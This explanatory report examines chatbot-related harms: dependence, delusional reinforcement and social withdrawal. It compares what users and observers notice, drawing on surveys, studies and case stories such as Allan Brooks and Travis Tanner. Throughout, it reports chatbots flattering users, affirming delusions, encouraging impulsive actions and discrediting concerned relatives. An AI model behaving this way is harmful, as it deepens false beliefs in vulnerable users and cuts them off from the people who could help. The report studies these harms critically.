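# What Clinicians, Families and Teachers Can Detect About Chatbot-Related Harm That Users Cannot

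## What harms are at issue, and who is placed to notice them?

Some people come to harm in connection with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user may be the last to notice, or may notice and tell nobody. Much of the evidence therefore comes from observers, meaning relatives, partners, friends, teachers, clinicians or anyone else besides the user who may notice harm.

Travis and Kay Tanner, who live near Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, gave CNN (2025) different accounts of the same few weeks. Travis, a 43-year-old mechanic, had started using ChatGPT at work, partly to communicate with Spanish-speaking colleagues. One night in late April 2025 he asked it about religion, and the conversation led to what he calls a spiritual awakening. He said he was more at peace, less angry and a more patient father to their four children. Kay said she had trouble getting his attention away from the chatbot at the children's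 bedtime, which they used to handle together, and feared he would lose touch with reality. She remembered him insisting that the chatbot was "a being", but Travis told CNN he knew it was not sentient.

Travis's account of his own chatbot use and state of mind is a self-report, and Kay's account of him is a proxy report. Researchers call a disagreement between two people reporting on the same person an informant discrepancy, which does not by itself show who is right. Travis could have been calmer than before and still absent at bedtime. He also answered the worry that he was losing touch with reality by saying that if believing in God counted as losing touch, a lot of people had done so.

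### Why chatbots agree, and why so little shows

Modern chatbots run on large language models. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, describe these models as enormous statistical machines for predicting language, trained to recognise patterns in text and generate more text that fits. The model produces a reply that suits the conversation so far, so if the conversation rests on a false premise, the reply may too.

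Chatbots also tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which is known as sycophancy. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) traces this to models that put user satisfaction ahead of accuracy or safety. Some versions are more sycophantic than others. Travis Tanner's awakening coincided with a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company admitted that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

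A sycophantic chatbot can turn even a user's objection into encouragement. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. In May 2025, a question about pi grew into a theory that ChatGPT presented as a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks protested that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT replied that his unusual perspective probably made him the right person for the discovery. Diel and colleagues report a proposed mechanism for what may follow in a long exchange, in which the user's beliefs shape the replies, the replies strengthen those beliefs, and the user expresses the strengthened beliefs in the next message.

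People nearby can see almost none of this, because confiding in a chatbot looks like texting. Of the 73 Belgian psychology students whom Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed about using chatbots for mental health support, 68 only ever typed, and 64 used a smartphone. Most of their conversations also lasted under 15 minutes, which left little to notice. Heavier use does show, as lost hours and late nights, but those signs don't reveal what the conversations are about. The husband in Futurism's *Poison Tongue* noticed that arguments he and his wife had resolved years earlier were coming back with new ferocity. He worked out only later that she had been going over their marriage in long conversations with ChatGPT.

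### Dependence, delusional reinforcement and social withdrawal

Dependence here means chatbot use that the person struggles to control and that displaces other activities or relationships. Long hours alone are not dependence. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, an analysis of 185 reports of harm, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) make this distinction by separating intensive from compulsive use. They count use as intensive if it fills most waking hours, or if the person has repeated sessions that last eight hours or more or run through the night. They count it as compulsive if the person has impaired control over it and either puts it ahead of other activities or carries on despite recognising the harm. Impaired control is harder for an observer to detect than long hours, because it depends on whether the person has tried to stop.

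Questionnaires for chatbot dependence are weak. Many borrow their items from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and Diel and colleagues found that nobody had yet checked them against clinical descriptions or assessments by third parties. One study in their review classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, a share so large that it suggests the scale includes a lot of ordinary use. Some scales also mix relying on a chatbot for answers with relying on it for company. Diel and colleagues warn against treating every attachment to a chatbot as an illness, since some users find the bond positive.

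A delusion is a false belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist interviewed in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, reserves the word for beliefs held with 100% conviction. Below that, some doubt remains, and another person can still challenge the idea. Delusional reinforcement happens when a chatbot affirms or elaborates a delusion so that the person holds it more firmly. Girgis thinks a chatbot's agreement might also strengthen odd ideas that are not yet delusions, raising conviction from 20% to 30%, or from 99% to 100%. He regards the step to 100% as irreversible, which would make it very valuable for an observer to notice early. Brooks's story does not fit this view well, because by his own account he fully believed in his discovery, yet he gave it up after Google's chatbot Gemini told him it was impossible.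 A clinician might have found that he had some doubt all along.

Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The National Academy of Medicine notes in its introduction to the interview with Girgis that this is not a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of how patients' chatbot use affects psychiatric care, says the same of the more careful term "AI-associated psychosis". The label "AI psychosis" also covers different situations. Girgis uses it to include people with an established psychotic disorder who stop their medication after talking to a chatbot, and thinks they are probably more common than the cases that reach the news. It is still unclear whether chatbots cause psychosis. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of possible mechanisms,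 no reported case has established that they do.

Social withdrawal is pulling away from other people, while withdrawal symptoms are the distress or agitation that follows when someone loses access to the chatbot or has it cut back. A parent who says that a son is "in withdrawal" could mean either. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of a companion app called Soulmate after it shut down. The users spoke of the loss as they might of a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service. These reactions show distress at losing a chatbot, but not whether the users still saw their friends.

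Morrin and colleagues found social isolation in 105 of the 185 reports they analysed, more than any other outcome. It is also the hardest of the three harms to attribute to the chatbot, since lonely people may seek one out. A study of 3,843 adolescents, cited by Diel and colleagues, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. A relative who sees someone retreating to a screen may be seeing a problem that began before the chatbot use.

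In practice these harms overlap. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It adds that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, broken sleep, less human contact and a narrowing focus on the chatbot, even when no single message looks unsafe.

### How many people this concerns

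Turning to a chatbot for comfort is fairly common, though most people don't do it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Since 51% used no chatbot at all, that is about a fifth of chatbot users. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, the share is one in five. The companion chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 4% of adults use them for companionship and 42% to search for information.

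Surveys that ask about more than emotional support give higher figures. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet bring personal, social or emotional questions to a chatbot. Pew's figure is the closer match for emotional support.

No survey shows how many of these people come to harm, though for delusions the share appears to be very small. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Outsiders have not been able to check this estimate, and it is not a count of people harmed by chatbots. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia in the general population at about 1%, so a service of that size would have many users with psychosis whatever its chatbot said to them. The estimate also misses anyone whose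 messages show no sign of illness. The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied cannot show how common harm is either, because they came through a support group's website from people who wanted to report harm. There is no comparable estimate for dependence, and any estimate made with the present scales would depend mostly on which questionnaire was used.

### What each observer can see

Relatives and partners who live with the user see when the person sleeps, whether they come to meals, how they treat the children and what has happened to old friendships. They also remember what the person was like before. Clinicians call this collateral information, meaning anything learned about a patient from someone else or from records. But relatives have little training in telling a delusion from a new enthusiasm or a religious conversion, and they are seldom neutral. Kay Tanner, for example,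 was worried about her marriage as well as her husband's health.

Clinicians are trained to examine a patient's mental state, including mood, speech, the form and content of thought, perception, and insight (the patient's awareness that he is unwell or that a belief may be a symptom). They can also press him on how certain he is of his beliefs. But they see him for an hour or less at a time and rely on what he chooses to say for much of what they learn. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man with first-episode psychosis who was guarded with clinicians, denied hallucinations and showed no disorder in the form of his thinking. His parents reported that he was growing more secretive, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

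Clinicians do see some chatbot-related harm. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 36% of psychologists said patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Each psychologist may have had only one such patient in mind, so these figures don't show how common either problem is among patients.

Teachers see a pupil most weekdays alongside others of the same age, so they can make comparisons that parents cannot. A teenager who seems merely private at home may stand out at school if the rest of the class still talks at lunch. But teachers do not see what happens at night. Friends may hear things that a person would never tell a parent or a doctor, though often in a version that causes no alarm. James, a man in upstate New York identified by his middle name in the same Michigan Public story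 as Brooks, had told friends he was excited about an AI project. They did not know that he had come to believe ChatGPT was alive, or that he had spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI.

The published evidence covers some of these observers more than others. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts, of which 95 were first-hand, written by the users themselves, and 90 were second-hand, written by someone who knew the user. Of the second-hand accounts, 40 came from first-degree relatives, 27 from partners and eight from friends. Teachers and clinicians do not appear as categories.

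Clinicians, families and teachers normally don't see the conversation, which is stored as a chat log in the user's account. Kay Tanner was one exception, because she had screenshots and her husband used the voice feature at home. Even a complete log would leave questions open. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind.

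### Not recognising harm and not disclosing it

Morrin and colleagues found that second-hand accounts mentioned loss of insight more often than first-hand ones. They suggest reduced insight may limit a user's "recognition or reporting" of delusional experiences, but acknowledge that relatives may simply write in about the more severe cases. A user may fail to recognise a delusional experience, or may recognise it but not report it, and an observer has to deal with each problem differently.

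James did not think anything was wrong with him while he was planning his rescue, which research on insight and on chatbots' constant agreement helps to explain. If someone had asked whether ChatGPT was harming him, he would presumably have sincerely said no. Questions about his sleep, his spending and the purpose of the project might have revealed more, because he could have answered them truthfully without first agreeing that he was ill. He eventually recognised himself in a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, and then texted it to his friends.

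Other users recognise the harm but tell no one. Brooks spoke of shame and embarrassment once he understood what had happened, and shame is a strong reason not to tell a spouse or an employer. Of the 42 Belgian students who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations. In a US survey that Kahlon and colleagues cite, most young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told no one. This silence does not necessarily hide harm, since most of the Belgian students rarely used chatbots this way and may have thought it not worth mentioning. People do admit some problems when a stranger asks. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of the chatbot users polled said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers. When users already recognise the harm, asking them directly and without shaming them may be enough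 to detect it.

Secrecy does not reliably show which of the two an observer is facing. James hid his project because he thought OpenAI would shut the chatbot down if it found out, so the false belief itself gave him a reason to hide it. Travis Tanner saw nothing wrong and described his awakening to a national broadcaster. The same person can also move from one condition to the other. While Brooks was telephoning government agencies, anyone who asked what he was doing would have heard about a threat to the world's encryption. After Gemini's answer, he knew exactly what had happened but was ashamed to say it.

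## Why can users fail to see the harm themselves?

People can be seriously ill without realising it, which psychiatrists call a lack of insight and studied long before chatbots existed. This is the best-established explanation for why some users miss the harm, but it applies mainly to psychosis and mania. Users with neither condition can also misjudge how a chatbot is affecting them. They may mistake its agreement for good advice, change their views too slowly to notice, or ask the chatbot itself whether other people's worries are justified. The evidence on these points is newer and, for some of them, very limited.

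### Loss of insight in psychosis and mania

The psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis defined insight as the "correct attitude to a morbid change in oneself". *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis*, a systematic review, treats his essay as a key moment in the study of insight. Psychiatrists used to think a patient either had insight or lacked it. By that standard 97% of patients in the International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia had none, according to *The assessment of insight across cultures*.

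Researchers now usually divide insight into three abilities. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia and their relationship with neurocognition* (Chen and Gao, 2026) lists them as awareness of having a mental illness, the ability to relabel strange experiences as symptoms, and recognition of the need for treatment. A person may have one without the others. For example, a user might agree that she is exhausted and needs a doctor but still believe that the chatbot is sending her prophecies.

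Clinicians mostly measure insight by interview. One common instrument, the expanded Schedule for the Assessment of Insight, has 11 items covering the three abilities, while a widely used rating scale for psychotic symptoms has only one item covering both judgement and insight. Patients fill in some questionnaires themselves, but they may be unable to see what they are being asked to report. Chen and Gao note that the instruments agree poorly with one another.

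Awareness of illness is distinct from what researchers call cognitive insight, the capacity to question and revise one's own beliefs. The 15-question Beck Cognitive Insight Scale measures cognitive insight by subtracting a score for self-certainty (confidence in one's own judgement) from a score for self-reflectiveness (willingness to consider other explanations and feedback). In one cohort that researchers followed for a year, awareness of illness rose while cognitive insight fell. If a chatbot's constant agreement harms insight, it seems most likely to do so by increasing self-certainty, but this is conjecture.

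Poor insight is common in psychotic illness. Chen and Gao estimate that it affects about 50–80% of people with schizophrenia. *Insight into psychosis in patients in the early stages of psychotic disorders* (Gorsic, Caratan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of around 30–50% for the early stages of psychosis. *Dimensions of Hallucinations and Delusions in Affective and Nonaffective Illnesses* cites nearly 50% for people with manic depression and psychosis. The ranges are wide partly because studies use different instruments to measure insight and partly because insight is a matter of degree. Among 67 patients in *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*, seven had no impairment of insight, 14 had minimal impairment, 25 mild and 21 moderate.

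Intelligence does not seem to protect people from impaired insight. In that group of 67, the patients with impaired insight scored higher on general intelligence than those with good insight (102.6 against 96.0). Chen and Gao report that performance on tests of memory, attention and reasoning correlates with awareness of illness at only about 0.17, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation between patients. A relative therefore has little reason to be reassured when a user defends his belief articulately.

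Insight into mania worsens as an episode intensifies and improves as it subsides. Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, assessed 52 inpatients in Taiwan and found that those with more severe mania had worse insight, with a correlation of about 0.81. The mania scale includes an item on insight, which must inflate that figure somewhat. The patients had also been in hospital for three weeks on average, so the study did not capture most of them at their worst. Earlier studies that Chang and Huang cite found that insight improves as mania subsides. A user who insists during an episode that nothing is wrong may therefore be able to give a good account of it afterward.

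None of this research looked at chatbot users. It applies directly to users who have a psychotic disorder or mania, and less directly to those who develop a delusion with no earlier diagnosis. It is of little help in understanding dependence, since many dependent users are not psychotic.

### Agreement that feels like good advice

People without mental illness can misjudge a chatbot because they like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this.

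Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across 11,587 prompts, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

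Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how such agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they looked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone.

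On a seven-point scale, people who received agreement rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

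Participants nevertheless preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live conversations, they said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the earlier version of the paper, they used such words about as often for the agreeable chatbot as for the critical one, so they apparently could not tell that they were being flattered.

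Knowing that advice came from a machine did not protect people from its influence either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. Travis Tanner said he knew ChatGPT was not sentient, but given this finding, his assurance is weaker evidence than it sounds that the chatbot had not influenced him.

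The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the critical version making people less sure they were right. They also lasted one session and mostly measured intentions. Nobody established who had been in the right in the real conflicts, so the experiments can't show whether agreement made people wrong. Still, people's view of their own conduct depended on which chatbot the researchers had assigned them, and they had no way of knowing that.

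Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. It found a severe risk of distorting reality in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300.

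Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They did so much less often than average when they had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, for instance by sending a partner a message it had written.

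One plausible explanation is that users can see the consequences of a bad action, while a false belief feels like understanding. But the difference in ratings comes partly from the method. The classifier identified unwelcome actions from remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" and false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users are unlikely to give a thumbs up when they express regret but probably will when they express gratitude. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them. Still, most users who had acted on a false belief, some by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, continued to believe it in the conversations analysed.

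### Drift without a fixed point of comparison

Harmful chatbot use often begins with ordinary tasks. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes how use moves from work, study or entertainment to personal and philosophical subjects as the chatbot proves useful and the user comes to trust it. Allan Brooks started with a question about pi, and Travis Tanner with messages to colleagues. If each conversation goes only slightly further than the one before, a user who compares today with yesterday will find almost no difference.

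In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues make a related argument about chatbot testing. Most safety tests score a single reply or a short scripted exchange, often of about five turns, whereas harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A chatbot may pass every check while the conversation as a whole becomes dangerous. Morrin and colleagues want testers to follow the entire dialogue and record when the user becomes more certain of a belief, whether the chatbot challenges contradictions, and whether the user will still consider evidence against the belief.

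A user who reads one reply at a time is in much the same position as a tester who scores one reply at a time. Scrolling back to the beginning might not help. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) distinguish a change in one belief from "epistemic drift", a lasting change in how a person forms beliefs. Someone who has drifted may have new standards for what counts as evidence and whom to trust. They would judge the early messages by those new standards, and might see only the first signs of what they believe they have discovered. This is theory, and Pollak and colleagues offer no data to test it.

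In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how users' language drifts during a conversation, using simulated people. They had a language model imitate Reddit users and hold 34-turn conversations with three other models. Some of the imitated users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling detached from reality. Their simulated versions used more delusion-related language as the conversation went on. In simulated users based on people from forums about subjects like cooking and engineering, such language stayed level or decreased.

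The experiment shows that two language models can push a conversation in this direction, but not that a human would follow. Each simulated user was based on only five of the real person's posts, and may have played the part more willingly than that person would have. The score also measured how closely the wording resembled posts from those forums, not conviction.

Sharma and colleagues have better evidence that real conversations escalate. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting reality, most grew more distorted as they went on, and users rarely checked the claims against anything outside the conversation. But the researchers could not follow the same person from one conversation to the next, so they could not observe change over weeks.

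There is some evidence that drift happens, but hardly any that users miss the harm *because* it is gradual. None of these studies asked real users whether they had noticed a change in themselves. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after each conversation how certain they feel and whether they would consider counterevidence, then following their sleep and behaviour. If the explanation is right, a brother who visits every two months should see the change in a man more clearly than his wife, who has adjusted to each small change along with him.

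### When the chatbot judges other people's concern

A worried relative can supply the comparison that the user lacks, unless the user asks the chatbot to judge the relative's concern. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users who feared surveillance or persecution repeatedly asked questions such as "am I crazy?" The chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Some of the supposed conspiracies included family members and colleagues. A man who believes that his wife is part of the plot will treat her concern for him as more evidence of it.

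This can happen without paranoia. In other conversations, users asked whether a partner was manipulating them, and the chatbot called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. The chatbot most often risked distorting a user's picture of reality on the subject of other people's thoughts and motives. It has only the user's account of those people. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view.

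Olisaeloka and colleagues note that family and friends may correct a mistaken idea, while the chatbot keeps affirming it. The published cases include a woman whose chatbot assured her that she was not crazy and a man whose chatbot explained away his detention.

These examples show that chatbots sometimes discredit the people who might help, but not how often this happens or whether the user would otherwise have listened. Sharma and colleagues published summaries written by a language model, and they acknowledge that such summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Sometimes users rejected other people themselves. Some of those who relied most heavily on Claude said that therapy "never fixed it for six years" or that family would not be helpful, and some avoided other support even when Claude recommended it. About a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe reliance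 came from users who had no other support left or had rejected it, so there may have been no observer for the chatbot to contradict.

The chatbot may also be right about the partner. Some people call a spouse unstable to control them, and a user in that situation may badly need someone to tell them so. From the user's account alone, neither the chatbot nor a later reader of the conversation can reliably tell whether the partner is doing this.

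### What other people can judge better

Personality psychologists have studied a more general version of this problem by comparing people's ratings of themselves with ratings by those who know them. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which uses two properties of a trait to predict whether the person or others will judge it better. Observability is how much the trait shows in behaviour, and evaluativeness is how good or bad it makes a person look.

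According to the model, people should judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. Others should be more accurate on traits seen as very desirable or undesirable, because people have too much at stake to see themselves clearly. Neither has an obvious advantage on neutral traits that are easy to observe.

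In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Vazire points out that motives can distort self-perception in many directions, including unflattering ones. Vazire's article for the Association for Psychological Science reports that when people rated their own intelligence and looks, some rated themselves too high and others too low, and the ratings had almost no relation to reality. People close to them gave generous ratings, often higher than the self-ratings, but still gave higher ratings to those who really were more intelligent or better looking. A parent can likewise be too kind about a son in general and still notice correctly that he is worse than he was.

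Vazire and Carlson attribute blind spots partly to missing information and partly to motivated distortion. An observer can supply missing information, for example by telling a user that he was online until four in the morning every night this week, a pattern he may not have noticed. Telling him will help less if he has a strong reason not to believe it.

Vazire studied personality in general, not illness or chatbot use, so applying the model to chatbot-related harm is an extrapolation. The model's predictions differ from one harm to another.

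| Harm | Where the observer should do better | Where the user should do better |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | What the chatbot use displaces, such as meals, work and time with children | Urges to use it and failed attempts to stop |
| Delusion | Whether the belief is plausible and out of character | What the belief is and how certain it feels |
| Social isolation | Whether the person has stopped seeing friends, if the observer knows those friends | Whether being alone feels lonely |
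| Low mood | Obvious changes, such as crying or staying in bed | How low the person feels, including thoughts of suicide |

Under the model, the gap between users' and observers' judgment should be largest for delusion. Few things reflect worse on a person than having lost touch with reality, so users should be poor judges of whether they have. But observers cannot assess a belief until they hear about it, and James's friends had not heard about his.

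With low mood, by contrast, the user should usually be the better source, and a relative who goes by appearances could miss a great deal. Mania is also a change of mood, and patients often fail to recognise it as illness, but they can still report how they feel. Someone with mania knows that he feels wonderful but is wrong about the reason.

The model describes what people know and does not address what they are willing to say. The research also does not support ranking observers above users in general. Vazire summarised several earlier studies and concluded that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

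### Users who do notice

Many users do see the harm, as the first-hand reports described earlier show. Sharma and colleagues found people who regretted a message drafted by Claude almost as soon as they had sent it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Such cases appeared in 0.018% of conversations, but that is probably an undercount, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

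Users can also describe their dependence accurately. In the conversations that showed the heaviest reliance, people wrote that they could not make a decision, could not keep their thoughts in order alone, and were afraid of reaching the message limit. Some had said they meant to act independently, then came back anyway. An observer would have struggled to learn any of this from watching them type. This fits Vazire's model, in which people know their own feelings better than observers do.

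Research on insight suggests that many users may still recognize the harm themselves. If 30–50% of people in the early stages of psychosis have impaired insight, at least half do not. Insight can also return. James regained his after a newspaper article about Allan Brooks gave him an outside comparison, which his own conversations had not. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that people who say they have been through AI psychosis have formed online communities.

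Recognizing the harm can also be painful. Chen and Gao report that people who are more aware of their illness tend to have more depression, lower self-esteem and a poorer quality of life, particularly if they have absorbed the stigma of mental illness. A user who has just understood what happened may need more support than before, and may look worse to his family even though he is thinking more clearly.

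Nobody knows what proportion of harmed users notice in time. People who write first-hand accounts have already recognised that something went wrong, while relatives are more likely to come forward about someone who has not. Other users half suspect a problem. Some kept asking Claude "am I crazy?", which suggests they had some doubt, though they may only have wanted reassurance.

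## What do relatives report that users do not?

Relatives write mostly about what has happened to the person, such as social withdrawal, a failing marriage or a refusal to accept that anything is wrong. Users write more about what they wanted from the chatbot, what it told them and how hard it was to stop. Nearly all the evidence for this difference comes from 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed in September 2026. The relatives in that set were not writing about the same people as the users were.

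### Who sent in the accounts

The accounts came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit founded by Etienne Brisson. A member of his family had a breakdown, according to Patriquin (2025). The man, whom The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* identifies as Brisson's uncle, had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. Brisson found little help for families, so he searched Reddit for similar stories and asked people to describe theirs on a Google form. Michigan Public reports that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week, and that the ten or so replies included six deaths or hospital stays.

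The project now runs a support group for users and families, with Allan Brooks and James among its moderators. It also does research and works with lawyers on lawsuits against technology companies. By March 2026 people had submitted 350 cases to it, according to a statement from Brisson that Futurism quoted. Some people who write to it may be considering a lawsuit.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned in 2023 that chatbots might be risky for people prone to delusions. He has since heard from many users and "especially from their relatives", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

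Morrin and colleagues analysed the survey responses that the project received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, with identifying details removed. Users wrote 95 of them. The other 90 came mostly from relatives and partners but also from friends, so "relatives' accounts" is a slightly loose name for this group. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read the accounts and marked which features each one described, such as a delusion, a lost job or a stay in hospital.

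The raters agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.52 for delusions and 0.58 for loss of insight (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed more on hospital admission (0.74), which writers usually state outright, and less on whether this was the person's first mental illness (0.35). Random disagreement tends to make two groups look more alike, so it probably did not create the largest gaps between users and relatives. But the wording makes it obvious whether a user or a relative is writing, so the raters must have known, which could have biased their ratings.

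### Where the two sets of accounts differ

The percentages below show how many accounts in each group described each feature.

| Feature | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |
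| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Use for emotional support or mental health | 30.5% | 5.6% |

Isolation shows the widest gap between first-hand and second-hand accounts. It appeared in 29 of the 95 first-hand accounts (31%) and 76 of the 90 second-hand ones (84%), a difference of 53.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42 to 66 points.

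Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the interval accounts only for chance. It is calculated as if the accounts were random samples from two larger populations, whereas these writers chose to come forward.

The same calculation for delusions gives a difference of 13.8 points and an interval from about zero to 28, so users and relatives may have described delusions equally often. They differed much more on insight. Relatives described loss of insight almost as often as delusions (54 accounts against 56), while users described it less than half as often as delusions (21 against 46). Relatives who described a delusion usually also described failing to argue the person out of it.

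Timing explains part of this difference. A user can write "I had lost touch with reality" only after he has regained some insight, so the 21 users who described losing insight were probably looking back. Relatives more often wrote while the symptoms were still continuing. The raters found continuing symptoms in 24 of the relatives' accounts and six of the users', and recovery in none of the relatives' accounts and eight of the users'.

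Relatives and users also noticed different things about the chatbot use itself. Relatives described intensive use, meaning very long hours, about twice as often as users did. Users described compulsive use, which requires impaired control, nearly five times as often as relatives did. Vazire's model would predict the second difference, because failed attempts to stop are hard to see from outside. The model fits the sleep reports less well. Users mentioned lost sleep somewhat more often than relatives did (18.9% against 12.2%), although someone who shares a bedroom with the user should be able to notice it easily.

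Relatives gave every kind of reason for chatbot use less often than users did, so the figures on emotional support are weaker evidence than they seem that users confide in chatbots without telling their families. Users mentioned work or education in 25.3% of accounts and relatives in 6.7%. For administrative tasks, which few people bother to hide, the figures were 12.6% and 2.2%. Relatives may not have known why the person started using a chatbot, or may have thought the reason irrelevant by the time they wrote.

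Only one relative described a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with 20 users. This may be because relatives rarely read the conversations, which makes second-hand accounts a poor source on what chatbots do. The users' figure depends on their memory of the conversations, and the raters' agreement on this item was only 0.44.

Ten users but only two relatives described depression, and these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. The figures for self-harm differ in the same direction, with four users and no relatives describing it. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide, which only relatives and friends could report.

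### What relatives and users say to each other

The Human Line Project's support group offers a less systematic comparison, but its users and relatives talk to each other. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes how the moderators came to set up separate channels for them. People who have recently come out of a delusion often want to discuss in detail the project they thought was real and why they believed the chatbot was alive. Families can find this very hard to listen to. Many have a relative who still believes, has disappeared or is in prison.

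A moderator on the family side, who goes by the name Dex, noticed that his wife had begun to behave erratically, treat him differently, and speak and write in what seemed to be a foreign language. "I had no idea what was happening," he told Harrison Dupré. He didn't discover until well afterward that she believed she was in touch with spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. They are now divorcing.

Dex learned from former users how good the experience felt, which he could not have seen in his wife. They spoke of having a purpose and of being important. He told Michigan Public that this is hard for a family member to face, because it made him wonder whether he had failed to give her those things himself. Morrin and colleagues' comparison could not detect these good feelings because its categories are nearly all symptoms, harms and losses. The feelings may still matter to a relative who wants to understand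 why the person keeps going back.

Chad Nicholls, a software engineer and father of four, could report a lot about his episode once it was over. He told Harrison Dupré that he had talked to ChatGPT through a headset from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m., that he slept less and less, and that his relationships with his family suffered. He believed that he and the chatbot were training all language models to feel empathy. A relative could have described the headset, the hours and the strain at home, but only Nicholls could say that the chatbot had told him he was uniquely qualified and had a duty to protect others.

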